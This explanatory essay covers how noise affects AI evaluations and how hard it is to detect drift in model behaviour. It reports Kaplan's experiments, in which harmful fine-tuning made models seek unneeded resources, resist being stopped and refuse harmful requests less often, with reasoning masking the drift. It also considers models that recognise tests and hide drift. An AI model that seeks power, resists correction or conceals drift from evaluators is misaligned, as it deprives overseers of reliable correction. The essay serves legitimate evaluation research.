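Suppose two models both score 50% on average. The first always gets the same half of all possible questions right and the other half wrong, while the second has an even chance on every question. On a fresh set of 100 questions, both models' scores have a standard deviation of five percentage points, because √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. If a tester repeats the same 100 questions, the first model gets exactly the same score, because all its variation is question noise. The second model's score varies as much as before, because all its variation is answer noise.

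A company that repeats a fixed test therefore removes the question noise when it compares a model's current results with its earlier ones, but a user whose tasks differ from week to week faces both kinds of noise.

Wang measured the noise in comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of models, with both models in each pair answering the same questions. Answer noise, which comes from a model varying its answers to the same question, was usually larger than question noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, question noise typically contributed less than half as much as answer noise to the standard error, the typical distance between a measured result and its long-run average.

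Averaging over many answers to each problem can make a comparison between models much more precise. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about six percentage points when the tester ignores that both models faced the same problems. Comparing the results problem by problem reduces it to four, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to one or two.

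Lowering the temperature does not have the same benefit. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the noise was answer noise at temperature 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. The models answered each question more consistently at the lower temperature, but a comparison on one set of questions was no more reliable a guide to how they would compare on another.

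Answer noise was larger than question noise in comparisons where much of the question noise cancels out, so it may not be larger in a single model's score. Wang's tests all marked answers as correct or incorrect, and it remains to be tested whether flattery or refusals vary in the same way.

### The AI judge

Unlike exam answers, replies can't be checked against an answer key to see whether they are safe, flattering or helpful, so testers often use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Messing had three judges assess 141 replies from four models on a safety test. Each judge scored every reply eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, which made 50,760 judgements in all.

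The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between the replies themselves accounted for 20.8%, and the wording of the instructions, on its own, for less than 0.5%. Most replies were clearly safe, so the judges disagreed mainly about the roughly 6% that were borderline.

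Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model under test and little from the judge. This seems to contradict Messing's result, but the two are compatible because Messing and Kaplan asked different questions. Messing asked how much the score would change with another judge. Kaplan used the same judge before and after a change, so any constant bias cancelled out. This works only if the judge itself stays the same, and a judge accessed through an alias may change.

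Published error margins usually leave this variation out. A common method calculates the standard error only from the spread of scores and the number of questions, ignoring the influence of the judge and the wording. According to the first version of Messing's paper, such standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. The current version gives 53 to 70% for its tests of safety and political ideology. A reported standard error of one point should therefore be between 1.7 and 2.5 points on the first estimate, and between 2.1 and 3.3 on the second.

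More data does not solve the problem. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of one set-up. A company that repeats exactly the same test avoids much of this error when it looks for a change, but not when it treats the result as a description of what users will experience with their own prompts.

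### Agents and their computing environment

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running a program, reading the output and editing the code. Small differences can grow along the way. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times in each combination of two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperatures. Each run covered the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and ended in different solutions.

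Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, it also reduced the average success rate in one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may also change the behaviour being measured.

Results on individual tasks vary much more than these averages. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested coding agents with and without feedback from a simulated user. The feedback came only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts had the same setup in both conditions. For one model, 11.5% of tasks still switched between pass and fail at temperature zero. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests planning and scheduling, and *AgentLens* (2026), which also tests coding agents, repeated runs with the same setup too.

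| Source and model | Identical runs | Tasks | Tasks with both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WatchPoint*, M2.7 | 2 | 980 | 11.5% |
| *WatchPoint*, GLM-5 | 2 | 820 | 12.7% |
| *ORAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 107 | 31% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 500 | 37% |
| *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 | 5 | 32 | 50% |

The share tends to rise with the number of runs because each extra run is another chance for a different result. The rows are therefore not a ranking of the models. Scores on a single task can also vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

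The average score can stay almost constant even when results on individual tasks vary. Half of the cases in *AgentLens* had mixed results, but the standard deviation of the overall score was only 0.94 on a scale of 100, because successes and failures largely cancelled out. Someone who relied on one of the unstable tasks would see it work one day and fail the next, even though the average barely changed.

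It is less clear how much of this variation comes from the computing environment. Bjarnason and colleagues mention how tools behave and when they respond as possible causes, but did not separate these from variation in the model. There is better evidence about the software around the model. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, by 17 models in six such programs. Apart from any effect a program had on all models alike, a model's score typically varied by about 3.5 points depending on the program.

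That variation is noise to someone comparing two published scores, but when a provider changes the software around its own product, a shift of the same size is a real change in what users receive.

### What one user can see

In the earlier example, the model refuses a borderline request 30% of the time. If many people each send it that request five times, about 17% will get no refusals and about 16% will get three or more. The first group might call the model permissive and the second might call it strict, although both are using the same unchanged system.

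Users have even less evidence, because they rarely send the same prompt five times. They ask different questions in different words, often partway through a conversation, and usually see one answer to each prompt. A single answer doesn't show how much the answers to that prompt vary. If Tuesday's reply is worse than Monday's, the user cannot tell whether Tuesday's question was harder, its wording happened to work less well, or the model happened to produce one of its worse answers. To find out, they would have to send both prompts many times in fresh conversations, which few people have reason to do once they have an answer.

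## How large must a shift be before it can be told from normal variation?

A tester can check whether a model's success rate has changed by grading its results in two periods and comparing them. The number of results needed depends mostly on the size of the change, and detecting a small change requires far more than most users ever collect.

### False alarms, misses and power

A tester can raise a false alarm, by reporting a change when the model is the same as before, or miss a real change. Researchers usually accept a false alarm rate of 5% or 1% and a miss rate of 20% or 10%, according to *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018). Power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size, so a miss rate of 20% means a power of 80%.

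Suppose a user gives a coding assistant 20 tasks a week and grades the results for four weeks before a suspected change and four weeks after it, for a total of 80 tasks in each period. Suppose also that the assistant's true success rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. Chance alone often produces a gap of several points between samples of this size, so the user has to ignore any gap smaller than about 13 points to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. The measured gap will be that large only about 31% of the time. If the user accepted a false alarm rate of 20%, the chance of detecting the fall would rise to about 57%.

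Users who did detect the fall under the stricter rule would also overestimate it, because they would have measured a drop of at least 13 points when the true drop was 10. If 1,000 people ran the same comparison on an unchanged assistant, about 50 would find a significant difference (one that passes the threshold), and about half of those would see a decline.

### How many results a comparison needs

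A standard formula gives the number of results, n, that a tester needs in each period to compare two success rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the success rate before the change and p₂ is the rate after it. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), so the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester ignores differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would exceed the threshold only half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

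Medical researchers use the same formula to plan trials. *Antidiabetic Effect of Fenugreek Seed Powder Solution* describes a trial meant to distinguish an outcome rate of 50% from one of 20%, which takes about 36 patients in each group. Changes in AI systems are often much smaller. The table shows three drops from an 80% success rate.

| Success rate after the change | Graded tasks per period | Length of each period at 20 tasks a week |
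|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 290 | over 14 weeks |
| 77% | about 2,940 | almost 3 years |
| 79.36% | about 62,000 | about 60 years |

In the first row, the variation is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. Dividing by 0.10² gives 37, and multiplying by 2.8² gives 290. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a reference table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 295 for the same two rates.

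The last row is based on the routing fault at Anthropic that at first affected 0.8% of requests. If every affected request failed, a success rate of 80% would fall to 0.992 × 80% = 79.36%. A large provider handles far more than 62,000 requests, but it would still have to grade the responses, and a typical programming test has only a few hundred tasks.

Hickey and colleagues note that halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample needed, because the difference is squared in the calculation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned language researchers that a small test set can reliably detect only large improvements. With 80 tasks per period, the user in the example has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if it is about 20 points, from 80% to 60%.

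Even these figures are optimistic for most users, because the formula assumes that results are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, and allowing for this tripled the standard error. The test was therefore about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. A programmer who spends a week on one project has a similar problem, because the project's tasks may succeed or fail for the same reason.

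### Asking the same questions before and after

A tester can reduce these numbers by asking the same questions in both periods, which statisticians call pairing. Pairing removes much of the noise that comes from the choice of questions, because neither period can get an easier set by chance.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has got worse after engineers make it cheaper to run. Both versions answer the same questions, and the test uses only the flips, which are the questions that one version answers correctly and the other does not. If neither version is better, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions produces 100 flips, 65 from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, so that the success rate falls by three percentage points. If the two versions were equally good, 65 or more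 of the 100 flips would go from right to wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

With pairing, the number of questions needed is roughly 2.8² × f / (p₁ − p₂)², where f is the share of answers that flip. For a fall from 80% to 77%, this gives:

| Share of answers that flip | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 440 |
| 10% | about 870 |
| 22.5% | about 1,960 |
| No pairing | about 2,940 |

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the smallest difference a test can detect depends on how often the two versions being compared disagree, as well as on the number of questions. This limit is not sharp, because a test with 80% power to detect a given difference will still detect one 70% as large about half the time.

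Pairing helps more when the model is more consistent. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model at temperature zero, sometimes on different hardware or software, and only 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores flipped. At that level of noise, a test could detect the 0.8% fault with about 6,600 questions instead of 62,000. Answers vary more at an ordinary temperature. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran a small unmodified model twice at temperature 0.7 on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, and the outcomes differed on nine of them (22.5%). If a model had an 80% chance of success on every question, 32% of its results would flip between runs and pairing would help almost not at all.

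Asking each question several times averages out some of this variation. In an example from Miller, a test of 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. Miller assumes that only some of the questions that are hard for one model are hard for the other. If exactly the same questions were hard for both, as might happen with two slightly different versions of one model, ten answers per question would reduce the detectable difference to 3.6 points.

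On real models, Kübler and colleagues detected very small declines. When they compressed the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points. A fall that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests. They also report detecting a fall of 0.29 points in a larger model on 20,282 questions, but this result is less certain. They counted a model as worse if any of three related tests gave a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Only two of the three did for this model, and the team had tried about a dozen altered models, so a false alarm is possible.

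The team also found a way to run such tests with less computation. In ten runs of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 12,032 exam questions, the results on 5,604 questions never changed. Leaving those out almost halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model produced. But the shorter test would miss a fault that affected only questions the model had always answered correctly.

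All of this requires someone to save the questions and the graded answers before the change. Few users do, and they cannot recreate the earlier answers once the old version is gone.

### Changes that an average hides

A test with many questions can still miss a change that affects only a few of them. When seven traits count equally towards an overall score, a fall in one trait lowers the overall score by only a seventh as much. In a preliminary experiment for Kaplan's October 2026 paper on drift, a model's overall score across seven traits fell by 2.6 points after training on harmful advice, which was well within the noise. Its score for declining power and resources it did not need fell by about 18 points. The experiment was small, and when Kaplan repeated the measurement with new questions, the fall in that trait was 12 points. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because he had chosen the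 trait for its large change.

Kübler and colleagues test the task that declined most separately from the average. The worst of several tasks will usually look bad by chance, so they simulate how bad it would look if nothing had changed. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points overall, which could easily have been chance. But a decline as large as the one on its worst task would appear in only 1.4% of simulations. Because they tested so many versions, this could still be chance, but testing only the average would have given no reason to look further.

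Changes in rare answers are harder still to detect. If the share of harmful replies rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, more than twice as many people receive one, but the share of harmless replies falls by only half a percentage point. Kaplan calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version to detect this change. Replies to the same question are not independent, however. In his data, using several wordings of each question multiplied the variance by up to three, and at that level the study would need about 12,000 replies from each version. One well-known test for this kind of misbehaviour has only eight questions, and collecting more replies to them does not make up for having so few questions.

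Gains and losses can also cancel out, as they partly did in GPT-4's medical exam answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared compressed models with the originals. Accuracy usually differed by at most two percentage points, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The paper proposes flips as a measure of how much a model has changed. Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip when nothing has changed, and that flips do not show whether a model got worse. In their tests, one compressed model flipped on 8.7% of questions without losing accuracy, while another flipped on 9.0% and got worse. A flip rate well above that of an unchanged model is evidence that a model has changed, and more losses than gains is evidence that it got worse.

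### Null tests and bounds on "no change"

A tester can learn what flip rate or score difference is normal by running a null test, which compares a model with itself. In the September 2026 paper on output quality, Kaplan had an unmodified model answer each of 220 prompts twice, and an AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 7. The true difference between the two sets of answers was zero, and the measured difference was −0.05 points (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08). The spread of the individual differences showed how much noise to expect when comparing the model with an altered version.

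Kaplan also checked for mistakes in the experiment itself by running the model with a faster method of generating text. In theory, this method does not change the model's output distribution, so any difference in quality would point to a software fault. During development, the check exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like real changes in quality.

A null test guards against false alarms, but "no significant difference" does not prove that nothing changed, because a very small test will rarely find a significant difference even when there is one. To test for equivalence directly, Kaplan decided before the main run that 0.3 points was the smallest difference worth caring about. He counted an altered model as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for its difference lay between −0.3 and +0.3. A version with its weights stored at 4-bit precision passed. Tighter limits require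 more prompts, and he estimated that an interval of ±0.2 points takes about 70 and one of ±0.05 about 1,100.

### How Kaplan measures drift

In October 2026, Kaplan applied the same method to drift in safety-related behaviour. He used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase.

The questions cover three traits. Thirty test self-interest, for example whether the model declines extra access or resources that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The last 35 are harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and test whether it refuses. Each of the first 60 questions has six wordings, which Kaplan counts as one piece of evidence because a model tends to answer all six similarly. An AI judge sorts the replies, and only a clearly safe answer counts as "aligned".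 On self-interest, a hedged answer counts as not aligned.

Kaplan then produced drift of known strength. He trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because any further training can change a model. Training Qwen on correct advice alone reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 31 percentage points when its reasoning was turned off. If he had compared the copies with the original model instead, he might have blamed the harmful advice for that drop.

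For the null test, every version answered every question twice. Each version's two samples typically differed by about three points on self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

The smallest detectable drift depended on the model's initial score. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, and the test could detect a drift of about three points. With reasoning off, Qwen scored about 85%, and Llama scored about 63%; the smallest detectable drift for these was between 6.5 and 11 points. The formula above explains part of this, since p(1 − p) is 0.05 at a score of 95% and 0.23 at 63%. To detect a drift of five points in the noisier cases, Kaplan would need between 50 and 140 questions instead of 30. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was between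 11 and 23 points.

However, when the starting score is high, the test can barely measure improvement, because a model that is already aligned 95% of the time has almost no room to get better.

### Drift that reasoning kept out of the answers

In Qwen, reasoning hid the effect of training on harmful advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

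| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The internal reading measures how far the model's activations have moved in a direction associated with seeking power, as a percentage of the movement in the copy trained entirely on harmful advice. Kaplan took these readings with reasoning off, before the model had written anything. They rose in step with the drift that appeared once he switched reasoning off.

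The result was similar on medical questions outside the training data. The same copy of Qwen, trained on data in which 75% of the advice was harmful, gave harmful answers to 2% of these questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Llama also drifted, by 19 points on self-interest when 75% of the advice was harmful and by 31 points when all of it was.

Even a short stretch of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run at 75% harmful advice, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and five points after 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before the model had finished. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence. In that experiment, the drift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with the filler and five with real reasoning. The effect of filler is uncertain, because it clearly reduced the drift compared with no reasoning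 in only one of four comparisons.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Or it may raise every version's score towards the maximum, which leaves little room for differences between them. This last effect is real but cannot account for most of a 30-point drift. Harmful reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies, so the model did not appear to be reaching harmful conclusions and then concealing them.

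The internal readings would not work well as an alarm by themselves. Training on correct advice did not make Qwen more self-interested, but it shifted the power-seeking reading by about twice as much as the harmful advice then added. An outsider who uses a model through an API cannot take such readings, but may be able to switch off the model's reasoning and repeat the test.

The experiment also shows why a result of "no change" needs a bound. With reasoning on, the 90% interval for the 75% copy put its drift on self-interest within 2.9 points of zero. This bound is useful, but it applies only to that setting and is somewhat too narrow, because it leaves out differences between servers, which varied by up to about three points in their readings of an unchanged model. At 25% harmful advice with reasoning off, the measured drift of 4.7 points was not significant, but the interval included a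 fall of as much as 9.2 points. The drift was probably real, because the same copy gave harmful answers to 8% of the medical questions, compared with none for the copy trained on correct advice.

Kaplan also tested whether bad examples could cause drift within a conversation, without any training. He placed 100 medical exchanges before each question, written as if Qwen had given the answers. Even when all the answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score after correct examples. But it ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 questions, which never happened after correct examples. A tester who looked only at the content of the answers would have missed that change.

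### How far the results reach

The paper is a single-author preprint on deliberately induced drift in two small models, and it leaves open whether reasoning also hides drift in larger models. Most of the copies came from a single training run, so the point at which drift became visible, between 75% and 90% harmful advice, is approximate. The difference between reasoning on and off is much better supported, because it appears at several levels of harmful advice and in both self-interest and the medical answers.

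The check on the AI judge was also limited. In the main check, Kaplan himself labelled only 20 of the 60 replies, while an AI assistant labelled all 60. The judge did poorly on replies based on a misreading of the question. Leaving those replies out did not change the main results, but it removed a six-point drift that Kaplan had measured in Qwen after training on risky financial advice.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. He found no sign that this had affected the results. The self-interest questions that looked most like a test showed no less drift than the others, and Qwen mentioned being tested most often after the harmful examples, when its answers did not drift at all. He did not study a model that deliberately hides drift. More questions would not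 expose such a model if it recognised them all as a test.

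## Why is a change harder to notice when no event marks it?

Statistics can show whether a model has changed only after someone decides to compare two periods. People usually do so because they noticed something, such as an announcement or a reply in an unfamiliar tone. A slow change may involve neither. Psychologists have studied this problem in vision since 2000, but there is much less evidence on how people judge conduct, data and chatbots that change slowly.

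### Slow changes in plain sight

When something in view changes suddenly, it produces a brief visual signal, called a transient, that draws the eye, so the observer can notice the change without remembering what was there before. Experiments in the 1990s showed that people often miss large changes when something hides the transient, such as an eye movement, a cut in a film or a blank screen lasting a tenth of a second. Psychologists call this change blindness, and most of them assumed that it required an interruption.

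Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, removed the interruption. They showed people photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds, such as the chimney of a house fading away. Participants knew that something would change, watched throughout, and then clicked where they thought it had happened. A second group saw the original photograph for about 11 seconds, a grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered photograph. A third group saw only one version and guessed what the experimenters might have altered. In a separate check, nine people saw one version replace the other instantly.

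| Share of changes located | Instant | Gradual | Interrupted | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appears or disappears | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| An object changes colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

For objects that appeared or disappeared, the difference between the gradual and interrupted conditions could easily be due to chance. A half-faded chimney also looks odd, which may have helped people spot some of the gradual changes. Colour changes have no such odd stage, and people found fewer of them when the colour changed gradually in view than when a grey screen hid the change, although with 12 people in each group this difference was only just significant. Some correct clicks were also lucky guesses. If people who saw no change guessed as well as the third group, only about 14% of the gradual colour changes were actually seen.

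Larger altered areas were no easier to find than smaller ones, and anyone who happened to look at the right spot could see the change happening. Simons and colleagues suggest that people expect any visible change to catch their eye, so they don't bother to memorise the scene, whereas people who know a blank screen is coming realise they will have to remember it. The team calls this explanation speculative, but one participant in a pilot study behaved as it predicts. Partway through, she stopped watching for the change and began to study the colours at the start of each film, close her eyes, and open them at the end to compare.

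People often miss gradual changes even in faces, which they pay close attention to. In *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) photographed scenes with three actors and made one actor's expression change between neutral and emotional over 12 seconds. On average, only 15% of observers saw such a change in a single viewing. When the expression changed instantly, other observers identified it 84% of the time. The 15% excludes answers that people described as guesses, so luck does not inflate it. Observers noticed changes in expression more often than gradual colour changes in the same scenes, so attention helped, but only a little.

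These early experiments had few participants. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a larger set of online experiments. In the main one, 923 people each watched a 20-second cartoon video in which a large central area, such as a car, changed colour over 16 seconds, while one to three other details each changed within a second. Viewers knew that parts of the picture might change, and afterwards they described what they had noticed. They reported 44% of the quick changes and 12% of the slow ones. For three videos in which yellow turned to orange, none of the 50 viewers noticed the slow change, but nearly 80% of another group noticed the same colour change when it was quick.

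In a version without the quick changes, 58 people still found only four of 174 slow changes, so the quick changes were not simply a distraction. Practice did not help either. When 82 people watched five videos each and had to report changes after every one, only three noticed any slow changes, and they noticed one each.

### What people remember of the earlier state

Someone who misses a change as it happens could still discover it afterwards by comparing the scene with their memory of how it began. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) investigated why this rarely happens. In their second experiment, 417 people watched videos in which part of the scene slowly changed, and 96.6% did not report the change, even after answering a question about the area where it had occurred.

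That question tested viewers' memory. At the end of the video, a cover hid the picture and a recorded voice named the area. The picture then returned with the area in one of several colours, and viewers said whether the area looked the same as it had just before the cover appeared. For some viewers the cover was plain grey, which leaves the most recent visual memory intact. For others it was a busy cartoon, which overwrites that memory and leaves only longer-lasting memory.

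After the grey cover, people accepted the final colour more often than the initial one. After the cartoon, they accepted both about equally often but were less likely to accept a colour from the opposite side of the colour wheel. In another experiment, the colour never changed. People who saw the cartoon cover accepted a similar colour that had never been on the screen about as readily as the one they had been looking at for 20 seconds.

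Frey and colleagues conclude that viewers hold two kinds of memory, neither of which reveals the change: a precise one that keeps updating and so mostly reflects the recent past, and a lasting one that is too vague to distinguish the beginning from the end. The evidence for a sharp division between the two is mixed, since the type of cover significantly affected the pattern of answers in the first experiment but not in the second.

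In the team's earlier videos, about three quarters of viewers failed to report a slow change from blue to yellow. The team points out that if vagueness were the whole explanation, people should notice a slow change between two such different colours. Many of these viewers probably remembered enough to tell blue from yellow but never compared the two.

In an experiment by Hollingworth and Henderson, which Frey and colleagues cite, observers did not notice the view of a scene slowly rotating, but they did notice when it jumped back to the original view. Their reference point had moved so far that they treated the rotated view as normal and saw the return to the original as the change.

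Something similar could happen with a chatbot. A user might remember an assistant as "helpful but a bit wordy", which may describe both the March and the June version. If the provider then restored the March version, the user might complain that the assistant had suddenly become strange.

### When the standard of judgement moves

Judging whether someone's conduct is acceptable is a different task from seeing a colour, but Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, proposed that people overlook gradual changes in both. Their paper is the best-known evidence for the idea, but it no longer offers much support. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a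 website that documents where the data in Francesca Gino's joint papers came from. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

The design is still useful because it separates the speed of a change from its size. In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. Each photograph came with someone's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. For half of them, the estimates stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the reported approval rates were 52% after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump.

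Even if those figures were sound, people may have noticed the bad estimates and approved them anyway, because doing so was slightly profitable. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, or 56 cents for a $14 estimate, and faced a one-in-ten chance of a $5 penalty for approving a bad one, an average cost of 50 cents. A second study addressed this by having people make their own estimates afterwards, with payment only for those close to the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the other group's $10.23. If these averages are taken at face value, the gradual rise shifted people's own idea of the right answer by about a dollar, far less than the four dollars by which the estimates had risen.

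In a related experiment on people's own dishonesty, those whose opportunities to cheat grew step by step cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. This result is about temptation and does not show that an onlooker would have missed the growth.

The way people record a trend also affects how large it seems. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people judged the same trend in climate data to be larger when they saw it as yes-or-no data than when they saw it as continuous data. A yes-or-no record makes a gradual change look more like an event. Suppose a user scores an assistant's work each week, and the score falls by a tenth of a point a week from 8.0. A graph of the scores shows a gentle slope. If the user only records whether the work was good enough, meaning a score of at least 7.0, the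 record shows eleven weeks of "yes" and then "no" every week after that.

The change is easier to notice in the second, yes-or-no record, but people may wrongly look for a cause in week twelve, when nothing special happened. This kind of record can also make a change harder to prove, because it discards information. If scores follow a bell curve, a tester who records only whether each one is above or below the middle value needs about 57% more scores to establish a small shift.

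### Drift across the turns of a conversation

Lu and colleagues could track drift within a conversation by measuring the model's activations, but a person chatting with the model sees only the text. That person will most naturally compare the latest reply with the one before it.

That comparison is a poor way to find drift. Suppose a chatbot's flattery, on a scale from −1 to 1, rises by 0.03 with each reply, while ordinary variation moves individual replies up or down by 0.1. No two neighbouring replies differ by more than the user would expect. After 20 turns, the flattery has risen by 0.6, nearly a third of the scale. Unlike the viewers of the colour videos, the user could discover this by scrolling up and rereading the first reply, but they would need a reason to do so.

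Even an abrupt shift within a conversation may go unnoticed if it coincides with a change of subject. When a user moves from small talk to tax, a colder tone from the AI seems to belong to the new topic. The obvious change of subject may hide the change in tone, as the blank screen hides a change in the visual experiments.

### Can people judge a chatbot's character from its replies?

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested this at MIT with 246 people and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They measured six traits inside the model, among them empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. For each trait, they averaged the activations from replies that expressed it and subtracted the average from replies that expressed its opposite. The result is a direction **v**. The trait's score at any point in the conversation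 is

s = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

where **a** is the model's activations at the end of the user's message, just before it begins to reply. A high score means that the model is in a state similar to the one in which it expressed the trait during the measurements. The scores closely followed the strength of each trait that the researchers had requested in test instructions, with an R² of at least 0.90.

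Everyone took part in two sessions, one with a plain assistant and one with a chatbot willing to play any character. In each session they read the chatbot's system prompt, predicted its six traits, chatted for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a static chart of the scores computed from the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message. The live chart also showed the history of one trait at a time and marked the trait that had shifted most in the latest update.

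The researchers measured error as the typical distance between a person's ratings and the model's internal scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first session, the error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for the plain assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. These are large errors. If the true scores were spread evenly over the scale, someone who rated every trait in the middle would have an error of 0.58. Ten minutes of conversation had not brought people's ratings any closer to the internal scores, whether the researchers used the scores from the start, the end or the average of the whole chat.

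Displays helped modestly in the second session. On the main measure, which compared people's final ratings with the chatbot's average scores, people with either display made smaller errors than people with none (d = −0.36, where d is the difference in standard deviations). A randomly chosen person with a display would be more accurate than one without about 60% of the time. The live display was better than the static one by a similar amount on this measure (d = −0.32), but had no significant advantage when the researchers compared the ratings with the chatbot's initial or final scores. Most of the benefit came with the role-playing chatbot, whose traits shifted more.

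People without a display also became more confident. After both sessions, they rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale than at the start, and their trust in it had risen by 0.27 points. Those who had seen a display showed no such increase. The rise in confidence was only just significant, and a significant change in only one group is weaker evidence than a clear difference between the groups. Still, it fits the visual experiments, in which people seemed to trust that they would see any change.

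### What the error in the MIT study means

Karny and colleagues treat the internal scores as the truth, which is the study's most debatable choice. One participant, who had the live display but ignored it, explained, "I can read how the AI responded and know whether it was honest". This participant gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating, although its empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. The replies did read as supportive. The participant may have missed something that mattered, or the score may have picked up a difference that never appeared in the text, in which case the participant judged the chatbot's behaviour correctly.

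The display groups had seen readings from the same instrument that was later used to grade them. The researchers reply that people had to combine many readings into one judgement, so they could not copy an answer. That is fair for the live display. But for the predictions before the chat, where the improvement was largest (d = −0.49), the chart was on the screen beside the rating form. The researchers describe that task mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

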